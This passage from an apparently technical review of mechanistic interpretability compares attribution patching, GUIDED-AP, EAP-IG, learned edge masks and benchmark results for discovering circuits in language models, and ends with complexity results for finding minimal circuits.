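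The bound assumes that effects are roughly additive, because interactions bias the subsampling estimates. The standard error doesn't include this bias, and more runs won't remove it. The test also assumes that the measurements are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true, but suggest a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the measurements, for anyone willing to use more compute on the statistics.

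Even when these assumptions hold, the bound covers only the separate effects of single nodes, on the prompts and metric used. Two nodes that back each other up may each have no effect when patched alone, and a random subset of 1% of the nodes will contain both only about once in 10,000 runs. Over several prompt pairs, the bound covers the average of the signed effects, so a node whose effect changes sign between pairs could be important on every prompt and still fall under the bound. A low bound is therefore good evidence against a large, consistent effect, but weaker evidence that the remaining nodes don't matter.

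### Learning from the errors

Each exact measurement of a node's effect also shows the error in that node's attribution patching estimate. GUIDED-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses these errors to improve the estimates for unpatched nodes.

On a single prompt, GUIDED-AP treats the neurons in one layer as follows.

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching, and divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate.
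2. Patch a pilot sample of 64 neurons, drawn equally from the groups.
3. Calculate the error of each pilot estimate and take the median.
4. Spend the remaining runs, 192 out of 256, on the highest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that is still unmeasured.

Suppose the errors in a pilot of five neurons are −0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.90. Adding the median, 0.04, to an unmeasured neuron's estimate of 0.10 gives 0.14. If the neuron's exact effect is 0.15, this reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.01. The mean is 0.20 because one neuron has a very large error. Adding the mean instead would give an estimate of 0.30 and triple the original error to 0.15.

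The shift helps only if most of the errors have the same sign. If half were 0.04 and half were −0.04, the median would be near zero and the pilot would be of little use. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of prompt-layer combinations, depending on the task.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDED-AP with using the same runtime to verify the highest estimates. They tested 100 prompts for each of three tasks, in three layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each. GUIDED-AP's average error per neuron was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. With the same budget, its error was 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B, where 256 runs cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. Some of the gain depends on numerical precision, because the reductions in Gemma fell to between 10% and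 23% when they recalculated the last step of the exact effects more precisely.

The pilot needs to be representative. Taking the median error from the highest-ranked neurons, which a researcher would verify anyway, raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma. Neurons with large estimates tend to have different errors from the rest, so the ordinary verification runs can't serve as the pilot.

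However, adding the same shift to every unmeasured estimate does little to find missed nodes, because it leaves the estimates' order unchanged unless their signs differ. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in Gemma. The improvement is mostly in the estimated sizes of the many small effects, where errors were already low. On a subset of the IOI prompts, attribution patching's total error was 1.47% of the total effect. Verification reduced this to 1.29% and GUIDED-AP to 0.95%.

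Whether that is worth the extra runs depends on the accuracy required. The table shows the error and time per layer for GUIDED-AP in Gemma, and what plain verification needed to reduce the average error to 1%.

| Task | GUIDED-AP | Verification to 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.94% in 2.08 seconds | 2,416 runs, 16.37 seconds |
| Factual completion | 1.20% in 1.30 seconds | 5,664 runs, 21.84 seconds |
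| Subject–verb agreement | 0.71% in 1.25 seconds | 32 runs, 0.43 seconds |

GUIDED-AP was 7.9 times faster on IOI, but it missed the target on factual completion, and plain verification took less computation on subject–verb agreement. If an error of 2% is acceptable, neither method is needed, because uncorrected attribution patching already achieved that on all three tasks.

Plain verification seems a better use of extra compute here than the second-order corrections for selected nodes described in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. On the IOI prompts, correcting 256 neurons took about 19 seconds per layer and left an error of 1.32%, while plain verification reached 1.29% in 2.6 seconds.

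### Errors that recur from prompt to prompt

With many prompts, GUIDED-AP can learn a separate correction for each node. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements across 50 calibration prompts and calculated the average error of the estimates for each measured head. They then added that error to the head's average estimate over 100 new prompts, without doing any patching on those prompts.

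On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in one model and 79% in the other, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the measured effects as the averages, without the estimates, gave much worse results. This makes sense if a head's effect varies more from prompt to prompt than the error of its estimate does.

On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same correction raised the error by 52%, probably because the heads measured on each calibration prompt were those with the largest estimates on that prompt. Suppose a head's error is 0.3 on the two prompts where its estimate is largest and −0.1 on eight others. Its average error is −0.02, but if only the first two prompts are measured, the correction is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 would increase the size of the average error from 0.02 to 0.32. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as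 the true average error and is less than twice as large.

The 75% and 79% figures also compare GUIDED-AP with uncorrected estimates, not with verification using the same total compute. Zhang and colleagues project that, in the cases where calibration helps, it would save as much compute as it uses after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, plain verification did better in every setting.

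GUIDED-AP can also use the calibration errors to choose which heads to verify on later prompts, but this was less successful. With 16 verification runs per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, the error on IOI was 12% lower than with plain verification in Qwen3-8B, but 29% higher in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On factual completion, it was 20% and 18% higher, respectively. The heads with the largest estimates already had most of the largest errors on that task, so using the calibration errors to choose heads added little.

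### Choosing a procedure

The choice depends mainly on the type of node, the number of prompt pairs, and how much it would matter to miss something.

1. Count the runs needed to patch every candidate. If that is affordable, do it, because the result has no false negatives among single nodes. This is often the case for layers, and for whole heads in a small model.

2. If it is not affordable, choose a ranking method. The table follows the advice of Kramár and colleagues.

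| Nodes | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Layers or groups of layers | Blocks | Subsampling |
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the query-key fix |
| Neurons, after their nonlinear function | AtP\* | Plain attribution patching |

3. Verify from the top of the ranking, and continue well past the number of nodes wanted. If the scores only serve to suggest where to look next, and a few false positives would do no harm, it may be reasonable to skip verification.

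4. If missing a node would be costly, for example because the conclusion is that no other neuron affects the answer, keep some runs for the random-subset check. Decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. If the bound is above that size, patch the nodes responsible for it and run more subsets. If a missed node would only make the explanation less complete, spend those runs on verifying more of the list.

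5. If the sizes of the unverified effects matter, set aside 32 to 64 runs for a representative pilot and apply the median shift. For average effects over thousands of similar prompts, learn a correction for each node instead, but choose the calibration prompts for each node at random. Then verify some of the corrected averages on new prompts before relying on the rest.

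## Do the highest-ranked mediators together make up the mechanism?

An exact effect measures what one patch does while every other part of the model runs as usual. A circuit is a group of parts that work together, and the parts with the largest separate effects don't always form one. Two parts may do the same job, so patching either one alone changes nothing, and later layers may compensate for a patched part. In tests, circuits built from ranked scores often reproduce most of a model's behaviour. But more accurate scores don't reliably give better circuits, and the circuits change with the method, the prompts and the required level of faithfulness.

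### Two parts that do the same job

Suppose the metric depends on two neurons,

$$M = h_1 + h_2 - h_1 h_2,$$

and each neuron is either 0 or 1. The metric is 1 if at least one neuron is on and 0 if both are off. The table gives the exact effects of patching in each direction.

| Base $(h_1, h_2)$ | Source | Patch $h_1$ | Patch $h_2$ | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
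| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In the first row, neither neuron seems to matter on its own, although switching off both removes the whole behaviour. In the second row, each neuron seems to account for the whole behaviour, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all four single patches exactly here, because the slope of $M$ with respect to $h_1$ is $1 - h_2$, which is 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. A better approximation can't help, because the single effects don't contain the missing information.

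Now suppose a third neuron contributes a little by itself, so that the metric becomes $M + 0.05h_3$. With all three neurons on in the base run and off in the source run, only $h_3$ has a nonzero effect, so it ranks first. But a circuit that contains only $h_3$ gives a metric of 0.05 when the other two neurons take their source values, which is less than 5% of the full model's 1.05.

Ranking the mediators in both directions would reveal this kind of redundancy. This takes only one more backward pass per prompt pair, because both forward passes have already been run.

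Two sets of scores still don't show which nodes belong together. If four neurons form two redundant pairs, each neuron gets the same scores whichever way they pair up, so a researcher has to patch some of them jointly to identify the pairs.

### Interactions within and between layers

For nodes in the same layer, a second-order expansion shows what the single effects leave out. If $\delta_i$ is the patch at node $i$, the joint effect of patching several nodes is approximately

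$$\sum_i \left(\delta_i \cdot \nabla_i M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i\right) + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

The first sum adds up the effect of each node alone. The second contains one cross term for every pair of nodes, where $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slopes at node $i$ change as node $j$ changes. In the example with two neurons, $H_{12} = -1$ and both patches are −1 in the first row of the table, so the cross term is (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1, which is the entire joint effect.

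With $N$ nodes there are $N(N-1)/2$ cross terms, or about 4.7 million for the 3,072 neurons in one MLP of GPT-2 small. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out of their correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* because they don't affect the ranking of single components. They say that measuring them would take on the order of $N^2$ Hessian-vector products. For nodes in one layer, $N$ products seem to be enough, because a product that uses only the patch at node $j$ gives $H_{ij}\delta_j$ for every other node $i$. But this would still take more computation than patching every node exactly, and it would leave out interactions among three or more nodes.

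Nodes in different layers can interact even if the model is linear. Suppose an early node $g$ feeds a later node $h$, with $h = g$ and the metric $M = h$, and both nodes go from 0 on the base prompt to 1 on the source prompt. Patching either node alone changes $M$ by 1, and so does patching both, because the patch on $h$ overwrites the value it receives from $g$. In a chain of 12 such nodes, the scores would add up to 12, although no patch can change $M$ by more than 1.

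The sum counts the same influence repeatedly, but a working circuit still needs every node in the chain. If a researcher keeps $h$ and corrupts $g$, $h$ recomputes its value from the corrupted input and the behaviour disappears.

### Later layers that compensate

Real models sometimes behave like the redundant neurons, but with a backup that becomes active only when something else fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced one layer's output at the final token with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred answer.

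They compared this change with the layer's direct contribution to the logit, which they found by passing its output straight through the model's last step. For most prompts and layers, the replacement did less damage than losing the direct contribution alone would have done. One would expect it to do at least as much, since it could also disrupt later layers.

The later layers had changed their outputs in two ways. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less when the attention layers contributed less to it. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

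If a layer contributes 10 directly and later layers restore 7 when it fails, its exact effect is a loss of 3. This correctly measures the effect of losing that layer alone, but understates what the layer does in the intact model. Patching the layer together with the later layers that compensate for it could cause a much larger loss than their separate effects suggest.

Self-repair of this kind doesn't seem to depend on an unusual training method. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads they found in GPT-2 small were caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But the Chinchilla model also repairs itself, and it was trained without dropout.

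McGrath and colleagues set out to automate ablation and concluded that self-repair, in which other layers compensate for an ablated one, makes this harder. Choosing components by their total effect doesn't fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer. The compensation was usually incomplete, so important layers still had some measurable effect. The experiments covered only whole layers of one model on one kind of prompt, so they don't show how often single heads or neurons hide each other's effects by compensating.

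### How well ranked edges recover a circuit

Despite these problems, ranked scores can give useful circuits. Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with ACDC on three tasks. They kept the top $k$ edges for every value of $k$ and checked each set against a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. For each set, they calculated the share of the known circuit's edges it included and the share of all other edges it included by mistake. EAP did best on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit had absolute scores above 0.25.

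EAP was much less accurate at estimating the effects of individual edges. On the Python documentation task, a linear fit between the estimated and exact effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.27, meaning that it explained 27% of the variation. The slope suggests that EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. Of the cases Syed and colleagues examined, the estimates were worst for edges leaving the token and position embeddings. They found the weak correlation surprising because EAP had recovered the circuits so well. Evidently, a method can rank most of the right edges near the top without estimating their effects accurately.

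Agreement with a known circuit is a limited test, though, because it doesn't involve running the new circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness directly. They ran GPT-2 small on the base prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the source prompt. If $m$ is the metric for this partly corrupted run, $b$ the metric on the base prompt and $b'$ the metric on the source prompt, then

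$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

If a model's logit difference is 3.5 on the base prompt and 0 on the source prompt, a circuit that gives 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.8.

They used scores from EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching, which let them separate errors in the scores from other problems. They looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They chose edges with a greedy procedure because it produced more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges. The table gives their main results.

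| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| IOI | Exact scores: above 0.8. EAP and EAP-IG: level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | Exact scores do better up to 500 edges, but all three methods pass 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher than EAP for small circuits |
| Naming the country of a capital | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher than EAP |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges |
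| Naming the category of an object | EAP-IG with KL divergence fully faithful at 2,000 edges, EAP about half |

The result for subject–verb agreement looks like the chain in which a circuit keeps $h$ but leaves out $g$. EAP selected many heads without selecting any edge into them, so those heads received only corrupted input. After the researchers removed them, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges had nothing left. EAP also gave a low score to an edge the circuit needed, the one from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

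Exact scores helped most on IOI. But on the category-naming task, the circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence was more faithful than either circuit from exact scores. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about that result because the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. A circuit that faithfully reproduces a behaviour can still leave out components that affect the behaviour in the full model.

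They also asked why EAP-IG's circuits were usually better than EAP's. EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact scores, and its top 50 edges included more of the exact top 50. But its scores did not have consistently smaller errors, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking. This suggests that getting a few essential edges right matters more than ranking all the edges accurately.

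Two circuits can share many nodes even when one of them works poorly on the other's task. The circuits for naming countries and for naming categories shared 58% of the nodes found in either. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86 for nodes), largely because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks.

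### The MIB benchmark

Most of these results come from GPT-2 small. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, extends the comparison to models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition built on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The organisers used only combinations of model and task in which the model answered at least 75% of the questions correctly, and scored the circuits on a hidden test set.

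Each team provided circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. The organisers measured the faithfulness $f(k)$ of the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges and combined the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that more strongly favor the right answer. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that work against that answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size match the full model. The table gives some results for CMD (lower is better) and CPR (higher is better).

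| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | CMD 0.01, CPR 2.30 | CMD 0.48, CPR 1.21 | CMD 0.35, CPR 0.85 |
| EAP | CMD 0.03, CPR 1.20 | CMD 0.15, CPR 0.26 | CMD 0.07, CPR 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | CMD 0.03, CPR 1.85 | CMD 0.02, CPR 1.63 | CMD 0.08, CPR 1.16 |
| Learned mask started from EAP-IG | CMD 0.03, CPR 2.37 | CMD 0.02, CPR 1.71 | CMD 0.07, CPR 1.16 |
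| Average of four methods | CMD 0.03, CPR 2.43 | CMD 0.02, CPR 1.88 | CMD 0.04, CPR 1.19 |
| EAP-IG with more careful edge selection | CMD 0.02, CPR 1.89 | CMD 0.01, CPR 1.71 | CMD 0.08, CPR 1.04 |

The first row is the most relevant to whether exact effects are enough. Exact scores gave the lowest CMD and nearly the highest CPR on GPT-2 small, but much worse circuits than EAP-IG on Qwen. Approximation error can't explain the Qwen result, because exact scores have none. Interactions between edges may be the reason, though these results don't isolate their effect.

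EAP-IG also didn't always improve on EAP. For Llama-3.1 on the harder science questions, the CMD was 0.18 with plain EAP, 0.22 with the usual form of EAP-IG, and 0.37 with a version of EAP-IG that moves activations instead of embeddings.

The last three rows of the table come from the competition. The average combines EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask, which tests edges jointly. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which introduced this average, claims the best overall performance on the leaderboard. But Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. They also didn't compare running times, and many combinations of model and task have no result for the new methods.

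A method can have a low CMD even if its small circuits are unfaithful. Both integrals give the same weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so circuits with more than 50% of the edges get half the weight. If faithfulness is 0 up to 50% of the edges and then rises linearly to 1, CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is about what random circuits score. But a method whose circuits are completely unfaithful below 1% of the edges and perfect above it would have a CMD of only 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, which is more than a person could easily study. Two methods whose CMDs differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 could therefore differ greatly in the faithfulness of the small circuits that researchers most want.

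*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also objects that a method that correctly finds edges working against the right answer will give them large absolute scores and include them early. This lowers the faithfulness of small circuits and makes CMD worse, even though the method has identified real parts of the mechanism.

The benchmark also favours edges over nodes in some cases, because including a node counts as including every edge that leaves it. Ranking nodes by attribution patching gave a CPR of 0.28 for GPT-2 small on IOI, barely above the 0.25 that the straight-line calculation implies for random circuits. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, ranking nodes gave 1.69, higher than the 1.00 from ranking edges with EAP. All of these circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron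 Basis* (2026) notes that this is a coarser setting than its own tests on neurons, so a good score doesn't show that a method would find the right neurons.

### Would another search find the same circuit?

Searches with slightly different prompts or settings often find quite different circuits. If a circuit describes how a model does a task, these searches should find roughly the same one. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet analysed the variance of EAP-IG in 2026 and found the method unstable when the prompts or its settings changed.

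Nikankin and colleagues, who submitted the method with more careful edge selection to the BlackboxNLP competition, found that some edges had EAP-IG scores that were positive on some examples of a task and negative on others. They repeatedly resampled the training examples, calculated the scores for each sample, and dropped edges whose scores did not have a consistent sign. Arad and colleagues think this may have made the circuits behave more like the full model, but it could also remove edges with strong effects that really differ between prompts.

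The source prompts are another cause of variation. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues try to avoid them by using only paraphrases of the base prompt. For each prompt, they average the gradients with respect to the model's weights over its paraphrases. Within each layer's attention heads or MLP, they look for directions that these averages share across prompts, then score each head and MLP matrix by its part in those directions. On 12 tasks in two small models, this did about as well as or better than EAP and its variants, and the top ten units on IOI were all heads from the published circuit. The method still produces one ranked list, so a circuit built from it has the same problem with redundant parts. Zhang and colleagues also judged the results by replacing units' activations with corrupted ones, so the evaluation still depends on source prompts.

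In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested consistency on a larger scale, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found a separate circuit by keeping the top 10% of nodes. They then defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

The overlap between each example's circuit and the task's circuit depended on the size of the nodes. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit when the nodes were whole heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% did when they were individual neurons. With RelP, the figures were 78.4% and 4.5%. A list of important neurons for a task may therefore describe the average over its examples without describing how the model handles any one of them.

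Li and Subramani also tested whether each circuit was specific to its task. They deleted it by setting its activations to zero, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting other tasks' circuits.

| Circuit | Extra accuracy lost from deleting the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | Same, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 0.7 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Neurons | 29.4 percentage points | 26.8 percentage points |

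Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent, but mostly because every task needed the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, except on IOI, where deleting the neurons did not affect accuracy. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

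These results don't necessarily mean that EAP-IG chose the wrong components. Its scores measure the difference between two prompts, while deleting an MLP removes everything the MLP does, including work that every task needs. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced activations with averages, but that also removes general functions. They suggest that sharing components across tasks may simply be how language models work. Even so, if deleting a circuit damages arithmetic nearly as much as IOI, the circuit explains little about IOI in particular.

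A circuit's size also depends on how faithful it has to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two versions of GPT-2 small further on the same text. One had standard training and the other had adversarial training, in which the token embeddings are changed slightly to make the model fail. Both versions then got more than 99% of IOI prompts right. Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG and recorded how many were needed to reach each level of faithfulness.

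| Faithfulness | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness, the standard model seems to have the simpler mechanism. At 95%, its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's and contains about half of all 32,491 edges. The counts are rough because Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so circuits listed as the same size may actually differ. But anyone comparing two circuits by size needs to report the required faithfulness, and preferably results at several levels.

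Going from 90% to 95% in the standard model takes 12,000 more edges. Perhaps many edges each contribute a little to IOI, or perhaps a much smaller set would reach 95% but the ranking doesn't put its edges at the top. Elimadi's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it tests only one set of each size.

### Learning the set directly

Learned masks search over sets of edges without ranking them first. De Cao and colleagues used this approach for neurons, and Bhaskar and colleagues developed Edge Pruning, a version for edges, in 2024. In general, such a method gives each edge a gate $i_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the base and source values of what component $u$ sends to component $v$:

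$$\text{input of } v = \sum_u \big[\,i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z_u'\,\big].$$

If every gate is 1, the model runs normally, and if every gate is 0, it runs as it would on the source prompt. The researcher uses gradient descent to adjust the gates while keeping the model's weights fixed. The loss is the difference between the masked model's output and the full model's, plus a penalty for every open gate. At the end, the parts of the model whose gates are mostly open form the circuit.

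All the gates change together, so the gradient for one edge reflects the current state of the others. In the example with two redundant neurons, let $i_1$ and $i_2$ be their gates, let the neurons be on in the base run and off in the source run, and let the penalty be 0.1 for each open gate. The loss is

$$(1 - i_1)(1 - i_2) + 0.1\,(i_1 + i_2).$$

Closing both gates gives a loss of 1, opening both gives 0.2, and opening just one gives 0.1. The method should therefore keep one neuron, which is enough to reproduce the behaviour. The single effects from the same prompts would provide no basis for keeping either neuron in top-$k$ selection.

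But the learned circuit leaves out the backup neuron, and the starting values determine which neuron is left out. With $i_1 = 0.95$ and $i_2 = 0.6$, gradient descent opens the first gate and closes the second. If we swap the starting values, it keeps the second neuron instead. ACDC has the same weakness, except that the neuron it leaves out depends on the order of its tests. The learned circuit also depends on the size of the penalty, much as ACDC's circuit depends on its threshold. Gates that end up partly open have to be rounded, which can change the circuit's behaviour.

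Learning a mask also takes more compute than ranking. For example, a hypothetical run of 1,000 training steps with 32 prompt pairs each would take 32,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, equivalent to about 96,000 forward passes. EAP-IG on 32 pairs takes the equivalent of about 512. The number of training steps doesn't have to grow with the number of edges, but memory can be a problem. *MIB* reports that uniform gradient sampling, another method that learns a mask, needed too much memory to run on the larger models tested, even with one example at a time on an 80-gigabyte GPU. It also reports that exact patching of every edge took too long on those models.

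Joint learning can save computation by starting from the scores of a faster method. In the BlackboxNLP competition, Mondorf and colleagues used EAP-IG scores to set the initial gates for Edge Pruning. On the IOI task, this raised CPR from 1.85 with EAP-IG alone to 2.37 on GPT-2 small, and from 1.63 to 1.71 on Qwen. It made no difference on multiple-choice questions with Qwen. CMD hardly changed. Joint learning can therefore improve on a good ranking, but these results don't show that it usually finds a very different or much more faithful circuit.

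### Ranking as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution patching can reply that it was never meant to identify a complete mechanism. Nanda proposed it as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to remove most of the edges, then running ACDC on the rest. On the Python documentation task, this combination recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone. Zhang and Wang also acknowledge that more accurate scores for single components don't show whether a circuit is complete or contains unnecessary parts.

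Following the ranking with further tests is a good answer to the objection that a ranked list is not a circuit, but those tests have to be able to find what the ranking missed. ACDC can only remove edges from a shortlist, so if two redundant neurons both scored zero and the researcher discarded them, ACDC cannot recover them.

A faithfulness test will detect that omission, because patching everything outside the circuit switches off both neurons. It won't detect the omission of only one, because a circuit that contains $h_1$ but not $h_2$ still has perfect faithfulness. The researcher can discover that $h_2$ is missing with the opposite test, which patches the circuit and leaves the rest of the model alone. The behaviour then survives, so something outside the circuit must be able to produce it.

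Attribution patching can also help find the missing part. With $h_1$ patched to 0, the slope of the metric with respect to $h_2$ rises from 0 to 1, and the estimated effect of $h_2$ becomes −1. Ranking the remaining nodes again in this state takes only one more forward and backward pass per prompt pair. Elimadi uses a related check that removes likely substitutes and looks for weak components that then become necessary. The circuits it produced in his experiment had only 10 to 14 nodes and were still far from fully faithful, so adding the backups did not complete the mechanism.

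## What can be proved about the mediators a search returns?

A faithfulness score comes from a finite sample of prompts and one choice of replacement values. A circuit that scores well may still fail on an untested prompt, and a smaller circuit may work just as well. Ruling out either possibility takes a proof. Researchers can now prove that some small image classifiers contain circuits that match the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. Proofs for language models are more limited. They show that a search would mostly choose the same components if a few of its prompts changed. Other proofs show that finding the smallest circuit is hard in general.

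### What a guarantee has to specify

To prove that a set of heads in GPT-2 small carries out the IOI task, a researcher first has to say how close the circuit's output must be to the model's, for example within 0.5 of its logit difference. They also have to choose the inputs, which could be one prompt, a list of 120 prompts or every possible text, and the replacement values for everything outside the circuit, such as zeros, averages or any activations that occur on IOI prompts. The claim is of little use unless the set is also small in some definite sense, because the whole model always reproduces its own behaviour.

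*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four such senses using a toy network with six components. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The first component equals $x_2$, the second and third both equal $x_1$, the fourth and fifth are both 1 when the inputs differ, and the sixth is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals $x_2$. Removing a component means setting it to 0.

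| Sense | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component breaks the circuit | All six, since removing $v_1$ breaks it |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit anywhere has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

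The locally minimal circuit contains two useless components. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone changes the output, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is enough. A search that tests one removal at a time, as ACDC does, can't find such a pair.

Even a cardinally minimal circuit can be an incomplete account of the mechanism, because it leaves out redundant backups.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

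GPT-2 small has $2^{144}$ sets of heads, but a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A navigation program quickly finds the shortest route between two cities without trying every route, and a clever method might also find the smallest circuit without testing every set.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that if P ≠ NP, no such method works quickly on every network. A method is quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not always quick to find. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

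The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. Adolfi and colleagues use networks with ReLU neurons and an output of 0 or 1. One of their proofs starts from the clique problem, deciding whether a graph contains $k$ points that are all connected to each other. They show how to turn any graph into a network that has a small enough circuit exactly when the graph has the clique. A quick way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

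The table gives their main results for a single input or a finite list of inputs. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is set to zero.

| What to find or decide | Result |
|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons | NP-hard |
| At most $k$ neurons that keep the base output when the rest take their values from any listed source input | NP-hard |
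| At most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard |
| At most $k$ neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given group | Hard in general, manageable for a small group |
| A quasi-minimal circuit, by removal or by patching | Quick |
| Neurons active above a threshold on one set of inputs and below it on another | Quick |

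The second row is closest to activation patching. Finding a sufficient circuit is harder still if the circuit must work on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult.

The search remains hard even if it is limited to small circuits. The number of runs needed to test every set of $k$ neurons grows roughly as $N^k$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, no general method can keep the exponent of $N$ fixed as $k$ grows, even if the network has few layers.

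Accepting a circuit that is close to the smallest size doesn't help much either. These results rule out quick methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, and methods that can get within any chosen percentage of it by taking more time. They also rule out several kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. They don't rule out a quick method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

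Attribution patching is quick in this sense, so keeping its top $k$ nodes can't always give the smallest circuit, however accurate the scores are. ACDC is also quick in this sense, so it can't solve the hard problems in every case. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

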